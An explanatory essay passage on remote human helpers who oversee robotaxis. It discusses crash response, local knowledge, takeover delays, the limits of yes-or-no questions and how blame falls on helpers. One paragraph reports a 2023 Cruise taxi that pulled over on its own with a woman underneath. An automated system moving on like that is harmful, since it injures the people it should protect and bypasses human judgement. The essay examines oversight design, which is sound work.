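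Remote helpers can also help after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo braked but struck a student, who walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane, and a helper called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise taxi pulled over by itself with a woman underneath. A helper who could rewind the video might well have seen her fall and kept the car still.

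Local knowledge is a weaker argument for the system as Waymo runs it. A remote helper who handled the same few districts every day would know that a street closes for a market on Saturdays, or that pupils cross at a particular corner. Helpers in a general pool serving several cities would lack most of this knowledge. The pool can give the company an overview that no single car has, but only if somebody looks at the requests together. For example, twenty requests from junctions where the traffic lights are out would reveal a power cut.

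However, delays can be serious even without a backlog. A police officer responding to a shooting in Austin in early 2026 needed to move a Waymo. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he was in the driver's seat after about 30 seconds, but needed nearly another minute, while in contact with the company, to switch off the automated system and drive the car away. That could be a long time in a medical emergency.

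The helper also has limited information. She can watch and rewind video of the street, but she cannot ask the man with the walking frame what he meant by waving. A yes-or-no question limits her further, because she cannot use her answer to mention anything the question doesn't cover.

Remote assistance at least involves an identifiable person. Aurora records each session under the helper's user ID, so an investigator can find out who gave which advice. This helps people learn from mistakes, but it also makes the helper easy to blame. She could become another moral crumple zone, because her mistaken "No" would be on record while the decision to let a single answer move the car would remain internal to the company.

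It would be fairer to the remote helper if she could reply that she cannot tell, and the car then stayed where it was until a second person had looked. The extra wait would do almost no harm at a school bus, but in a citywide power cut it would lengthen the queue, so the company would still have to decide beforehand which questions need a second person.
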